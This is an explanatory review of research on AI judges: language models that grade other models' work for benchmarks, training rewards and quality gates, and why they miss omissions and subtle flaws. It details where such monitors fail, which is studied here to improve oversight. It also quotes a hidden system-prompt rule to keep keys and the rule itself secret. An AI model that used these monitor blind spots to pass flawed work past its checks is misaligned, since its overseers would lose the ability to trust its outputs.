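# The asymmetry between confirming quality and finding hidden flaws in AI evaluators

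## How AI judges work and how their misses are counted

An AI judge is a language model that assesses work, usually written by another model. Developers turned to AI judges because the alternatives scale badly. Older automatic metrics compare an output with a reference text and become unreliable when a question has many good answers. Human reviewers are slow and expensive. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 hours of skilled labour to put yes-or-no labels on 2,458 items.

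When researchers check AI judges against people or against known errors, they repeatedly find that the judges recognise good work and requested features fairly reliably but miss subtle errors and omissions. Researchers disagree about why. Some think omissions are missed because they leave nothing in the text to check, while others think judges accept work too readily. Some think judges can find flaws but do so only when something makes them search, and others blame the instructions and systems around the judge. Deciding between these explanations requires counting misses carefully, because a judge can score well on the usual measures while missing most flaws.

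### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judging as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the output being assessed, C is everything that comes with it, and ŷ is the verdict. C always includes some statement of the task. It may also include a source document (the article behind a summary, the transcript behind a medical note), a correct answer for comparison, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that task. In the investment-banking tasks studied in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the median rubric has 104 criteria, and the judge marks each one "met" or "unmet".

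An AI judge may accept or reject an output, score it from 0 to 10, choose between two outputs, or list its findings. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pointwise" for judging one output alone and "pairwise" for comparing two. The results can conflict, as when a judge gives output A a 5 and output B a 4 but prefers B when it sees them side by side. Missed flaws are mostly a problem in pointwise judging, because the judge has no better version to compare with the output.

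The judge in that formula sees only x and C. If a model reports that it saved a file but never did, even the most skilled judge cannot tell from the text of the report. You et al. therefore distinguish these fixed-context judges from agent judges, which can open files, run code or look up facts before deciding.

Developers use AI judges in three main ways. On benchmarks, the judges' verdicts are combined into a model's published score. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, so training reinforces any flaw the judge accepts. Judges also serve as quality gates, checking outputs before people rely on them. OpenAI runs a large gate of this kind for program code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

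### Three contrasts that run together

The claim that AI judges confirm quality better than they find flaws can mean at least three things, and papers often switch between these meanings.

The asymmetry can mean that judges accept sound work more reliably than they reject flawed work. Peng and colleagues give an example condensed from a real case. A coding assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention the rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but cites the rule by name. A judge checking whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions answers yes, because the assistant refused. The same judge would presumably also pass a refusal that didn't mention the rule, and be right. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern in *Judging the Judges*, where thirteen models marked trivia answers. Many of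 the judges approved about the same number of right answers, but the number of wrong answers they rejected fell quickly as judge quality dropped.

The asymmetry can also mean that judges spot added errors (wrong or altered content in the output) better than omissions (required content that is missing). Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that commercial software for drafting clinical notes had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Anyone can check an added error like this against the transcript, but if a note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, every sentence in it may still be true.

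Or the contrast may be between conspicuous and subtle flaws, whatever their kind. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. They rated its built-in judge "medium" at catching replies in the wrong language, which are conspicuous. In a subtler case, a customer asks for the total on a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then asks to confirm the order. To notice that the assistant has lost or repriced the order, a reviewer must compare the last turn with one several turns earlier. The judge caught almost no errors of this kind, partly because its rubric had no heading for them.

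These contrasts are independent of each other. An omission can be conspicuous, such as a report's missing conclusion, and an added error can be subtle, such as a dose of 50 mg where the transcript has 15. Many experiments vary two or three of these contrasts at once. Thakur and colleagues illustrate the trivia errors with a question about the Tudor monarchs. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of 2024, rejected 98.3% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, such as James I, but only 33.9% of answers that gave part of what the question required, such as "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. Blindness to omissions, weakness on subtle flaws, and leniency would each explain that gap about equally well.

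### Detections, false alarms and the threshold between them

Two rates describe a judge that either accepts an output or flags it. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Both are needed to assess a judge, since one that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

Measuring either rate requires an answer key. Some researchers make one by planting a flaw in a sound output, so they know what is wrong and where. Others collect natural flaws that people or tests later found. These are more like the flaws that occur in real use, but any that nobody found are not counted.

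The names for these rates can be misleading because papers differ on what counts as a "positive". *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which had models check feedback on student programs, treats a valid output as the positive case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which is about correcting benchmark scores for judge error, does the same. A "false positive" in these two papers is a missed flaw. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) treats a violation as the positive case, so a "false positive" there is a false alarm.

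| Source | The "positive" case | Name for the detection rate | What a false positive would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | a valid output | true negative rate | a flawed output that the judge accepts |
| Lee and colleagues | a correct answer | specificity | a wrong answer that the judge accepts |
| Collot and colleagues | a violation | sensitivity, or recall | a sound output that the judge flags |
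| Dücker and colleagues | an unmet criterion | recall | a met criterion that the judge marks unmet |

From here on, all such figures appear as detections and false alarms, whatever the original authors called them.

Both rates depend on the flag threshold, which is how much suspicion a judge needs before it flags an output. When a judge returns scores, someone sets the threshold explicitly, for example by flagging everything at 7 or below. A judge that answers yes or no also has a threshold, but it is implicit in the model and changes with the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) records acceptance rates 20 to 30 points above the human consensus when the worked examples in the prompt leaned toward acceptance. An equal lean toward rejection produced no matching drop.

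Developers may deliberately set a high threshold for reporting flaws. Trębacz and colleagues want training-time checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if the checks are over-sensitive. For the reviewer that programmers see, they accepted somewhat fewer detections in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a noisy tool. They show a finding when the expected benefit, if it is correct, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. A low detection rate under such a threshold may reflect that policy more than any inability in the model.

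### Separability

Researchers measure a judge's separability, which is how well its scores distinguish flawed outputs from sound ones across all thresholds. Moving the threshold trades detections against false alarms but cannot make the scores more informative. A judge with good separability and too high a threshold is easy to fix by lowering the threshold. A judge with poor separability will either miss flaws or raise many false alarms, wherever the threshold is set.

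The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The AUC equals the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen flawed output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Comparing random outputs brings in noise, because one may be longer or on a harder topic than the other. Paired discrimination removes that by comparing each flawed output with its own sound twin, the same text without the flaw:

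paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed twin scores lower + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

If the flawed twin scores lower in three of ten pairs, the scores tie in six, and the sound twin scores lower in one, the result is (3 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.6, with each tie counted as half. A judge that gives every output the same score gets exactly 0.5, so a judge can score at "coin flip" level without being erratic. Across eight judge designs, Fox and colleagues obtained 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. They treat the measure as a ceiling because in real use the judge never has the twin.

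### A thousand outputs

Suppose a judge receives 1,000 outputs, of which 75 are flawed. It accepts 96% of the sound ones and catches 25% of the flawed ones. These hypothetical numbers are close to what Jain and colleagues measured.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 888 | 37 | 925 |
| Flawed | about 56 | about 19 | 75 |
| Total | about 944 | about 56 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 888 sound outputs and roughly 19 flawed ones, so its accuracy is about 90.7%. A judge that accepts everything would be right 925 times, for a higher accuracy of 92.5%, even though it catches no flaws. Dücker and colleagues found the same problem in their banking data, where a judge that always answers "met" would score 66.3%.

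The judge achieves little as a filter. Of all the outputs, 7.5% are flawed, and about 6% of those it accepts still are. Only one in three of the outputs it flags has a real flaw. When the judge is used to grade a benchmark, it also understates the differences between models. Collot and colleagues show that a judge multiplies the true gap between two models by the difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, here 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. If one model produces flawed work 17.5% of the time and another 7.5%, the judge flags 7.7% and 5.6% of their outputs, so it measures a ten-point gap as about two points.

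The judge still does better than chance. It catches 19 of the 75 flaws, while flagging 4% of outputs at random would catch 3. The table doesn't show why it misses the other 56. Its scores may separate flawed outputs from sound ones but with the threshold set too high, or they may hold little more information than the table already shows. One pair of rates is a single point on the curve, and the explanations for the asymmetry imply different results along the rest of it.

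Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound outputs accepted and the share of flawed outputs caught. The judge described above scores about 0.61, correctly ahead of the accept-everything judge at 0.50. In one of their cases, 8.3% of outputs were violations. Judge A caught 76% of them with 15% false alarms, and judge B caught 57% with 8%. B had the higher plain accuracy, but A had the higher balanced accuracy. For the present question, the two rates need to be kept separate, because a judge that accepts 60% of sound work and catches 61% of flaws would get almost the same 0.61 as the lopsided one.

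Strong judges can do far better than the one in the example. On Peng and colleagues' single-criterion questions, judges reached a balanced accuracy of up to 94.7% for research reports and 89.4% for coding sessions, compared with 94.5% and 90.5% for human annotators. However, each question specified what to look for, guidance that a judge searching for unknown flaws doesn't have.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that the supervisor could not reliably assess unaided. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described the aim for code as keeping people's ability to verify it growing as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers almost always report a judge's reliability as agreement with human ratings. But when most work is sound, agreement consists largely of approvals, and human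 ratings don't record the flaws that people overlook. A supervisor needs a judge to catch those flaws, and only the judge's detection rate, read alongside its false-alarm rate, measures how well it does so.

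## The case that judges cannot see what is missing

A judge can confirm that a clinical note records a patient's penicillin allergy by finding one sentence that says so. To confirm that the note has left nothing out, the judge needs a list of everything the note should contain and has to look for each item. The simplest explanation for missed omissions starts from this difference.

A judge can find added errors by comparing each claim in the output with the source. The output gives it a complete list of claims to check. To find omissions, the judge needs a list of required items, which usually nobody has written down. The source document is a limited substitute because it also contains material that the output should leave out. A consultation transcript might include a patient's allergy alongside small talk, repetition and symptoms that turned out not to matter. The judge has to work out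 which of these remarks belong in the note before it can detect that one is missing.

Finding a fabrication and finding an omission both involve noticing that something is absent. If a note records a physical examination that never happened, a judge has to read the whole transcript to be sure of the error. But the note mentions the examination, so the judge knows what to look for, whereas nothing in the note points to an omission. If that is the real obstacle, judges should do much better when given a list of what to check for.

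### Acceptable sets and authored sets

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the argument into set notation. They studied models that write the standards for other models' work, such as answer keys and test suites. V is the set of all candidate answers. The acceptable set, S\*, contains every correct answer. The authored set, Ŝ, contains the answers the model put in its key. An over-inclusion is an answer in Ŝ but not in S\*, and an omission is an answer in S\* but not in Ŝ.

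Suppose a question asks for words meaning "quick" and the key reads "fast, rapid, swift, green". A reviewer who checks whether "green" means quick will find the error. Now suppose the key reads "fast, rapid, swift" but should also include "speedy". Every word in the key passes the same check, as it would if the missing word were "fleet" or if nothing were missing. To find the omission, the reviewer has to think of "speedy" unprompted, which whoever wrote the key failed to do.

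Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal reviewer, who never errs about whether a named candidate belongs in an answer key, can expose any wrongly included answer with one question but can never certify that the key is complete. They assume that the reviewer cannot check every candidate outside the key and has no independent guarantee of completeness, such as a count of the acceptable answers. If a key listed three of five acceptable words, knowing the total would reveal that two are missing, but not which two.

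This result is about information and applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't explain a weakness specific to AI. A reviewer with luck or knowledge can still find the gap by thinking of the right word.

A review that only strikes out wrong entries therefore makes a key more precise but never more complete. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in a school-assessment system with 43,227 scored items, in which a model reviewed each drafted key. Over-inclusions fell from round to round while omissions rose. Among the failed fill-in items, the system's grader cited omissions 316 times and over-inclusions 33 times. However, when the researchers re-ran the grader on the same items, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts, so the ratio suggests that omissions were more common but doesn't reliably show by how much.

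Applying the argument to judges takes some care, because gaps in answer keys and gaps in rubrics cause opposite errors. A judge rejects good work (a false alarm) when its answer key lacks an acceptable answer, but accepts flawed work when its rubric lacks a requirement. Most of Chen and colleagues' evidence concerns answer keys.

### What reviewers of answer keys find

Their review experiment directly tests whether a model notices a missing entry. It used 240 items from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each item, the reviewing model received a meaning, an example sentence and a proposed key, and named words to remove or add. Every key came in three versions: the complete set of correct words, that set plus two wrong words, and that set minus two correct ones. The reviewing models came from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models whose names include their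 size in billions of parameters.

| Reviewer | Planted inclusions caught | Planted omissions recovered | Wrong removals per clean key | Unsupported additions per clean key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The 7B and 14B models added about one word per key even when nothing was missing, but they rarely added the words that the researchers had deleted. The 72B model recovered more of the deleted words, but it also added about five and a half words to each complete key. That looks more like a lower threshold for adding words than a better ability to detect gaps. Some of the additions may have been right, though, because WordNet doesn't contain every real synonym.

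To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with fixed lists. They gave the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as "ends in s", so that every question had a definite answer. Across 114 lists, it caught 94.3% of planted inclusions and 63.6% of planted omissions, a far smaller gap than in the original test. But it also removed words from 64.0% of the keys with no planted errors and added words to 54.4% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for inclusions and 9 for omissions. The 95% interval for omissions runs from −1 to 20 points, so the omissions it caught may reflect little more than its tendency to add words.

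Subtracting false alarms is probably too harsh, because any addition to a clean key seems to count as a false alarm, while a recovery counts only if the reviewer names one of the deleted words. The same applies to removals, so the ordering should stay the same, but 0.09 may understate what the reviewer noticed.

More importantly, this reviewer had all 15 words in front of it, so it could have checked each one without having to think of anything unprompted. The proof about ideal reviewers assumes that such a full check is impossible, so it doesn't apply here. Any remaining gap between 0.30 and 0.09 must come from how the model worked through the list.

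### Judging one item and listing them all

Chen and colleagues measured that difficulty separately. They gave models 240 lists of 15 words, with rules of the same kind, in two versions of the task. In one, the model judged a single word at a time, and in the other, it listed every word that satisfied the rule. They scored both versions with F1, which for a list is twice the number of correct entries divided by the combined length of the model's list and the true one. F1 drops when the model leaves out correct words or includes wrong ones.

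From the 3B to the 72B version of Qwen2.5, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. When the tasks used whole numbers instead of words, with rules such as "is even", judging scores were 0.94 to 1.00, but listing scores were only 0.66 to 0.79.

Format explains part of the gap between listing and judging. The 3B model was partly failing to copy, since 42% of the words it wrote were not on the list. When the 14B model had a box to tick for every word, its listing score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its 0.76 for judging. The low listing scores are not simply a result of models stopping too soon. A 7B model without instruction training listed 8.5 words on average where 4.9 were correct, and it scored no better.

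Two changes closed or nearly closed the gap. When the models wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it to the list, the three sizes tested, 3B to 14B, scored between 0.98 and 1.00. They could state the rule but failed to apply it throughout the list in a single pass. Letting the models reason before answering also worked. GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, matching its judging score, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.96, within 0.04 of its judging score. The models presumably used the extra text to test the words one by one, which turns an open listing task into a series of closed questions.

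Both remedies need a compact rule, and no such rule generates all the synonyms of "quick". Chen and colleagues did not test reasoning on the synonym task, but they had models sample ten lists, pool them and filter the result themselves. The pooled lists contained at most 55% of the acceptable set, and words missing from a model's first list were usually missing from the other nine too. After filtering, the final scores were no better overall than those from a single attempt.

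### Test suites and training rewards

For program code, the "key" is a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with expected ones. Chen and colleagues had models write suites for the 164 problems in the HumanEval+ benchmark from the problem descriptions alone. They ran 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect programs through the suites. Only 19% to 42% of the correct programs passed the suites written by Qwen2.5 models. When asked directly whether a program was correct, the same models reached F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90.

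The details suggest that these suites failed because they were far too strict, not because they were blind to omissions. Treated as judges, they had a detection rate of 94–98% and a false-alarm rate of 58–81%. When the researchers examined 164 suites by the 14B model, 70% ran without trouble but rejected even the reference solution because their expected outputs were wrong. The models had invented requirements or miscalculated answers rather than forgotten what to test.

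A repair experiment confirms that the 14B model had chosen inputs that expose incorrect programs but got the expected outputs wrong. Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong expected output with the output of a known-correct program. The share of the model's test suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 20.7% to 69.0%, and the repaired suites still caught 94.6% of incorrect programs.

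Reasoning helped less reliably here than with the word lists. On 80 of the problems, it raised the share of correct programs that Opus 4.8's test suites accepted from 49% to 79%. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 39% to 32%, which could be noise. When a known-correct program is available, developers can discard any suite that rejects it. Doing so cut false alarms to about 5% or less on programs similar to those the suites had been run on, but left only 5–39% of the suites.

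Defective keys also harm training. In Chen and colleagues' reward experiment, the 14B model wrote synonym keys for 2,400 items, and its keys contained about half of the acceptable words. The researchers then trained two copies of a 3B model by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for answers in these keys and the other for answers in WordNet's full sets. The model trained on the 14B model's keys ended at 72.6% accuracy and the one trained on WordNet's sets at 91.1%. The WordNet-trained model scored higher in all six pairs of runs.

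That figure overstates the harm, because WordNet supplied one model's reward and was also used to score both models. In a cleaner version, the task was to give whole numbers satisfying rules such as "between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or by 5", so the set of acceptable answers was exact. The authored keys in that version contained 92.6% of the right answers, and the harm was 1.9 points.

Omissions weren't the main source of damage on the synonym task either. Before training, 26% of the answers that the authored keys rewarded were wrong by WordNet's standard, while only 11% of the right answers went unrewarded. The keys lacked half of the acceptable words, but mostly ones the model seldom produced. Contrary to Chen and colleagues' prediction, training did not suppress correct answers missing from the keys.

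### Deleted lines and the attention explanation

Another version of the argument, from Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), blames the architecture of language models. In *AbsenceBench*, they gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks, built from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes on GitHub. A simple program could solve all of them by comparing the two texts. Of the 14 models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on code changes.

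Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes at the same rate as they had deleted lines. Three models found almost all of them in the poems, with scores near 99.5, and scored at least 86.2 on the code changes. The same models scored 56.9% lower on average with deletions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is responsible. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the network design behind most language models, draws on earlier text. Each token (a word or piece of a word) produces a "key", and the model compares all the keys with a "query", which represents the information needed at that point, to select which tokens to use. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so it has no keys there and nothing marks where it used to be.

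Fu and colleagues tested the idea by putting the words "missing line" at every gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Reasoning helped much less. In the two models tested with and without it, reasoning raised scores by an average of 7.9% relative to the original and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. Fox and colleagues apply the same explanation to judges of clinical notes. Markers cannot help there, because whoever places one must already know where the gap is.

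The marker result is suggestive, but it can be explained another way. A marker gives the attention mechanism something to attend to, and it also shows the model where to look, which would help anyone comparing two long texts by eye. The markers also left much of the problem unsolved, since Claude still scored only 64.9 on code changes with every gap labelled.

The comparison with insertions is also uneven. A sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a Victorian poem or a block of code, so a model can spot it without consulting the original. A fairer test would insert lines that fit. The missing lines do have keys, because the model has the complete original in its input. It could look for each original line in the copy, but finding the ones with no match takes many small comparisons, much like listing the words that satisfy a rule.

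A limit built into attention should also persist from one transformer to the next, but on most of AbsenceBench it did not. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a machine-readable format for describing benchmarks, includes a rerun of 3,278 AbsenceBench tasks on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The rerun used one set of prompts from the original paper and another that was more generic.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, original test | Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | Claude 4 Sonnet, generic prompts |
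|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 72.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Number sequences | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Code changes | 40.0 | 44.7 | 23.4 |

The model lost points on the code-change tasks by listing too many lines as missing, although the scores alone look like the earlier failure. It recovered 99.9% of the missing lines with the original prompts and 92.6% with the generic ones. But it listed 13 lines per task with the original prompts and 26 with the generic ones, when fewer than four were missing.

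These are the final scores. The first full run went badly on long inputs and scored 71.3 and 58.6 pooled over all tasks. The researchers then split the work into chunks, added checks and repeated the chunks that needed it, which raised the pooled scores to 96.1 and 91.6. The models were able to do the task, but they needed this careful setup to do it well. The benchmark's own site, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original results at the top of its leaderboard, so it doesn't show how the models of 2026 would do.

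Fu and colleagues had warned that solving their benchmark, AbsenceBench, would not prove that models handle omissions well, because it tests only plain deletions and supplies both texts. The original document serves as a complete list of what should be there, so AbsenceBench removes the obstacle that the list argument describes and measures how well models compare two texts. Later progress on the benchmark weakens the claim that attention cannot register gaps, but it does not show whether a judge can find omissions without a complete list, and judges usually lack one.

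### Deleted steps and invented facts

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, used a task closer to ordinary judging. Four models were given worked solutions to school mathematics problems, without reference solutions, and judged whether each answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained an invented supporting fact.

| Judge | Intact solutions flagged | Deleted steps flagged | Invented facts flagged |
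|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed solutions with a deleted step 78–99% of the time. If judges have particular trouble seeing what is missing, they should flag invented facts more often than deleted steps. Only the largest judge showed this pattern, flagging invented facts six times as often. The three smaller judges missed both kinds of flaw about equally. Qwen2.5-3B answered "valid" to 148 of 150 solutions, so its results are weak evidence about omissions in particular.

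The deleted steps also may not have been flaws. Madiraju points out that the judges had to say whether the answer followed, not whether every step was written down, and that a reader can often supply a missing step. Good solutions often omit steps. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) used GPT-5 to count how many steps of a reference solution were missing from models' solutions to competition problems. Even among solutions with correct final answers, the average share missing ranged from 39% to 57%, depending on the model and on whether it could run code. Some of those gaps were real shortcuts, while others appeared because the solution took a different valid route. A judge that flagged every missing step would raise many false alarms.

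Madiraju's other experiments produced the opposite pattern. The same four models answered questions instead of judging solutions, and each question included a premise that the problem didn't support. When one model was asked for a total in dollars and told that Jones was born in Ohio, it replied that it couldn't determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. When told instead that Jones sold each item for $3, it calculated $42 and raised no objection. The four models declared the question unanswerable 8 to 30 points less often when the premise was usable than when it was useless.

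The same pattern held for intermediate results. The smallest Gemma model recovered the correct final answer far more often when Madiraju deleted a value from a chain of reasoning than when he replaced it with a wrong one. For values late in the chain, the model recovered the answer 98% of the time after a deletion and 35% of the time after a replacement.

The premise experiment needs a caveat, because accepting what a questioner stipulates is normal in conversation and nobody had told the models to reject unsupported premises. Even so, the replies about Jones are evidence against a general inability to notice what is missing. The model noticed and named the missing value when it needed the price to continue. A gap stops a model that is calculating an answer, but a judge reading a finished solution already has the answer and can reach the last line without needing the missing step.

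Madiraju's experiment can't show whether judges would find more of those steps if the task made them necessary. He did not instruct the judges to check that every step was present, and he included no solutions with plain arithmetic errors, which any careful judge should reject. Without those controls, a habit of answering "valid" would explain the results for the three smaller judges as well as an inability to see gaps would.

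## Added errors and omissions in clinical notes

An experiment needs three kinds of output to show that judges have particular trouble with omissions: sound outputs, copies with something important missing, and copies with something wrong in them. Fox and colleagues built such a set from medical consultations in a study of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to sign. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of scribes' errors, so a judge that can't detect omissions will miss much of what goes wrong.

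### Building notes with a known gap

Most of the consultations came from two public collections, and Fox and colleagues wrote the rest. PriMock57 has British GPs talking to actors, and ACI-Bench has simulated American clinic visits. Both collections include notes by clinicians, and researchers usually score an AI-written note by comparing it with the clinician's.

That comparison assumes the clinician's note is right. Fox and colleagues had a model check 98 of these notes against their transcripts, and it found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. More than half of the discrepancies in PriMock57 were missing facts. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The check was strict and PriMock57's notes are terse by design, so the counts don't show that the clinicians wrote bad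 notes. But a scribe measured against such notes could lose marks for recording something the clinician left out.

Fox and colleagues therefore took the answer key from the transcripts. A model that saw only the transcript wrote a fact sheet, supporting each required fact with a short quotation. Three further model calls checked the sheet for unsupported facts, trivia, and anything that could not have come from the transcript. A model then used the sheet to repair the clinician's note, and the repaired note became the sound version in the pair. To test the method, they ran the extraction on consultations they had written themselves, for which they already had lists of the facts, and it recovered 646 of 650 facts.

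Removing a fact from a clinical note was difficult because these notes repeat information. Of the facts the researchers mapped in the sound notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. They tried to remove 126 facts completely, but 55 of the edited notes failed a check by models from two developers, often because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. They therefore also built pairs in which they deliberately left a trace. Of the 293 omissions in the main test, 150 removed the fact completely, 86 left a fragment of it, such as part of the original sentence, and 57 left a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

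They also graded each omission by severity. A critical omission could plausibly change the patient's care or create a safety risk, a supporting one weakens the record, and a peripheral one has no clinical consequence. When two models graded facts without written definitions, their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, two models from different developers reached 0.66 on a larger set of items. Where the models disagreed, the benchmark used the lower grade.

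The finished set has 500 pairs, of which 298 are omissions and 202 are added errors. Five omission pairs came from consultations used to develop prompts, so the main test used 495 pairs and 112 sound notes.

### Eight versions of one judge

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. Fox and colleagues varied the setup in three ways. They asked either only whether the transcript supported everything in the note (faithfulness), or also whether the note left out anything important (completeness). The judge either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. They asked it either once or eight times, combining the eight answers. The last three columns below cover omissions in single notes, judged without the twin.

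| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added errors | Paired, omissions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.503 |
| Faithfulness | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.512 |
| Both | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.542 |
| Both | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.562 |
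| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.549 |
| Both | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 0.573 |
| Both | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.575 |

Every version did much better on added errors than on omissions. The four faithfulness versions were not told to look for omissions, so their low omission scores are weak evidence. The four versions that checked for both are a fairer test, and even the best of these reached only 0.634 on omissions, against 0.939 on added errors. When asked once for a score covering both, the judge gave the note with a fact removed the same score as the intact note in 63% of the omission pairs.

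The versions were nearly useless for judging single notes. The two that caught about 40% of omissions also flagged about a third of the sound notes. Lowering the flag threshold would not have made the others useful, because AUC never rose above 0.575.

Nearly all the added errors were critical, compared with about half of the omissions, and this difference could exaggerate the gap. But on critical omissions alone, the best version scored 0.683, still far below 0.939. It scored 0.690 on complete removals, 0.607 when a fragment remained and 0.526 when a restatement remained.

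### A second model and an outside check

Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight versions with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using identical prompts. Paired discrimination was 0.951 and 0.961 on added errors and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so the gap remained. But Gemini did noticeably better on single notes. When asked an ordinary open question about the whole note, scoring faithfulness and completeness together, it detected 19–21% of omissions in each of three runs, with false alarms between 0.9% and 3.6%. How poorly such questions work therefore depends partly on the model. Fox and colleagues could not switch off Gemini's reasoning completely, which may have contributed to the better result.

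Fox and colleagues also tested the detection of added errors on MEDEC, an outside collection of physician-labelled clinical texts, each either correct or containing one wrong statement. On 300 texts, the best of the eight GPT-5.4 versions had an AUC of 0.811 and detected 51.3% of the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate. On omissions in Fox and colleagues' own notes, the same version had an AUC of 0.575. MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge had to recognise clinically wrong statements without a source, which is a somewhat different task.

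They also used MEDEC to test the effect of a completeness instruction. Adding one to an otherwise identical prompt raised the detection rate from 87.8% to 96.8% and the false-alarm rate from 52.8% to 72.9%. The two prompts had AUCs of 0.800 and 0.811 and detected the same share of errors at a matched 10% false-alarm rate. MEDEC contains no omissions, so the instruction can't have helped the judge find any, and instead made it more likely to flag both sound and flawed texts.

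### Remedies that failed

Most attempts to improve the judge on omissions had the same result. Averaged over the eight versions, asking about completeness raised paired discrimination by 0.052, and replacing a yes-or-no answer with a score raised it by 0.053. Asking eight times raised it by 0.036. Combining all three raised it from 0.500 to 0.634, but the judge was still not usable on single notes. Fox and colleagues count a judge as usable if it detects omissions more often than chance would explain, with false alarms at 10% or below.

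Another change of wording worked better than that. The prompt for their company's production judge included the statement "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, but deleting it and adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1% throughout. An explicit instruction can therefore improve detection, though paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

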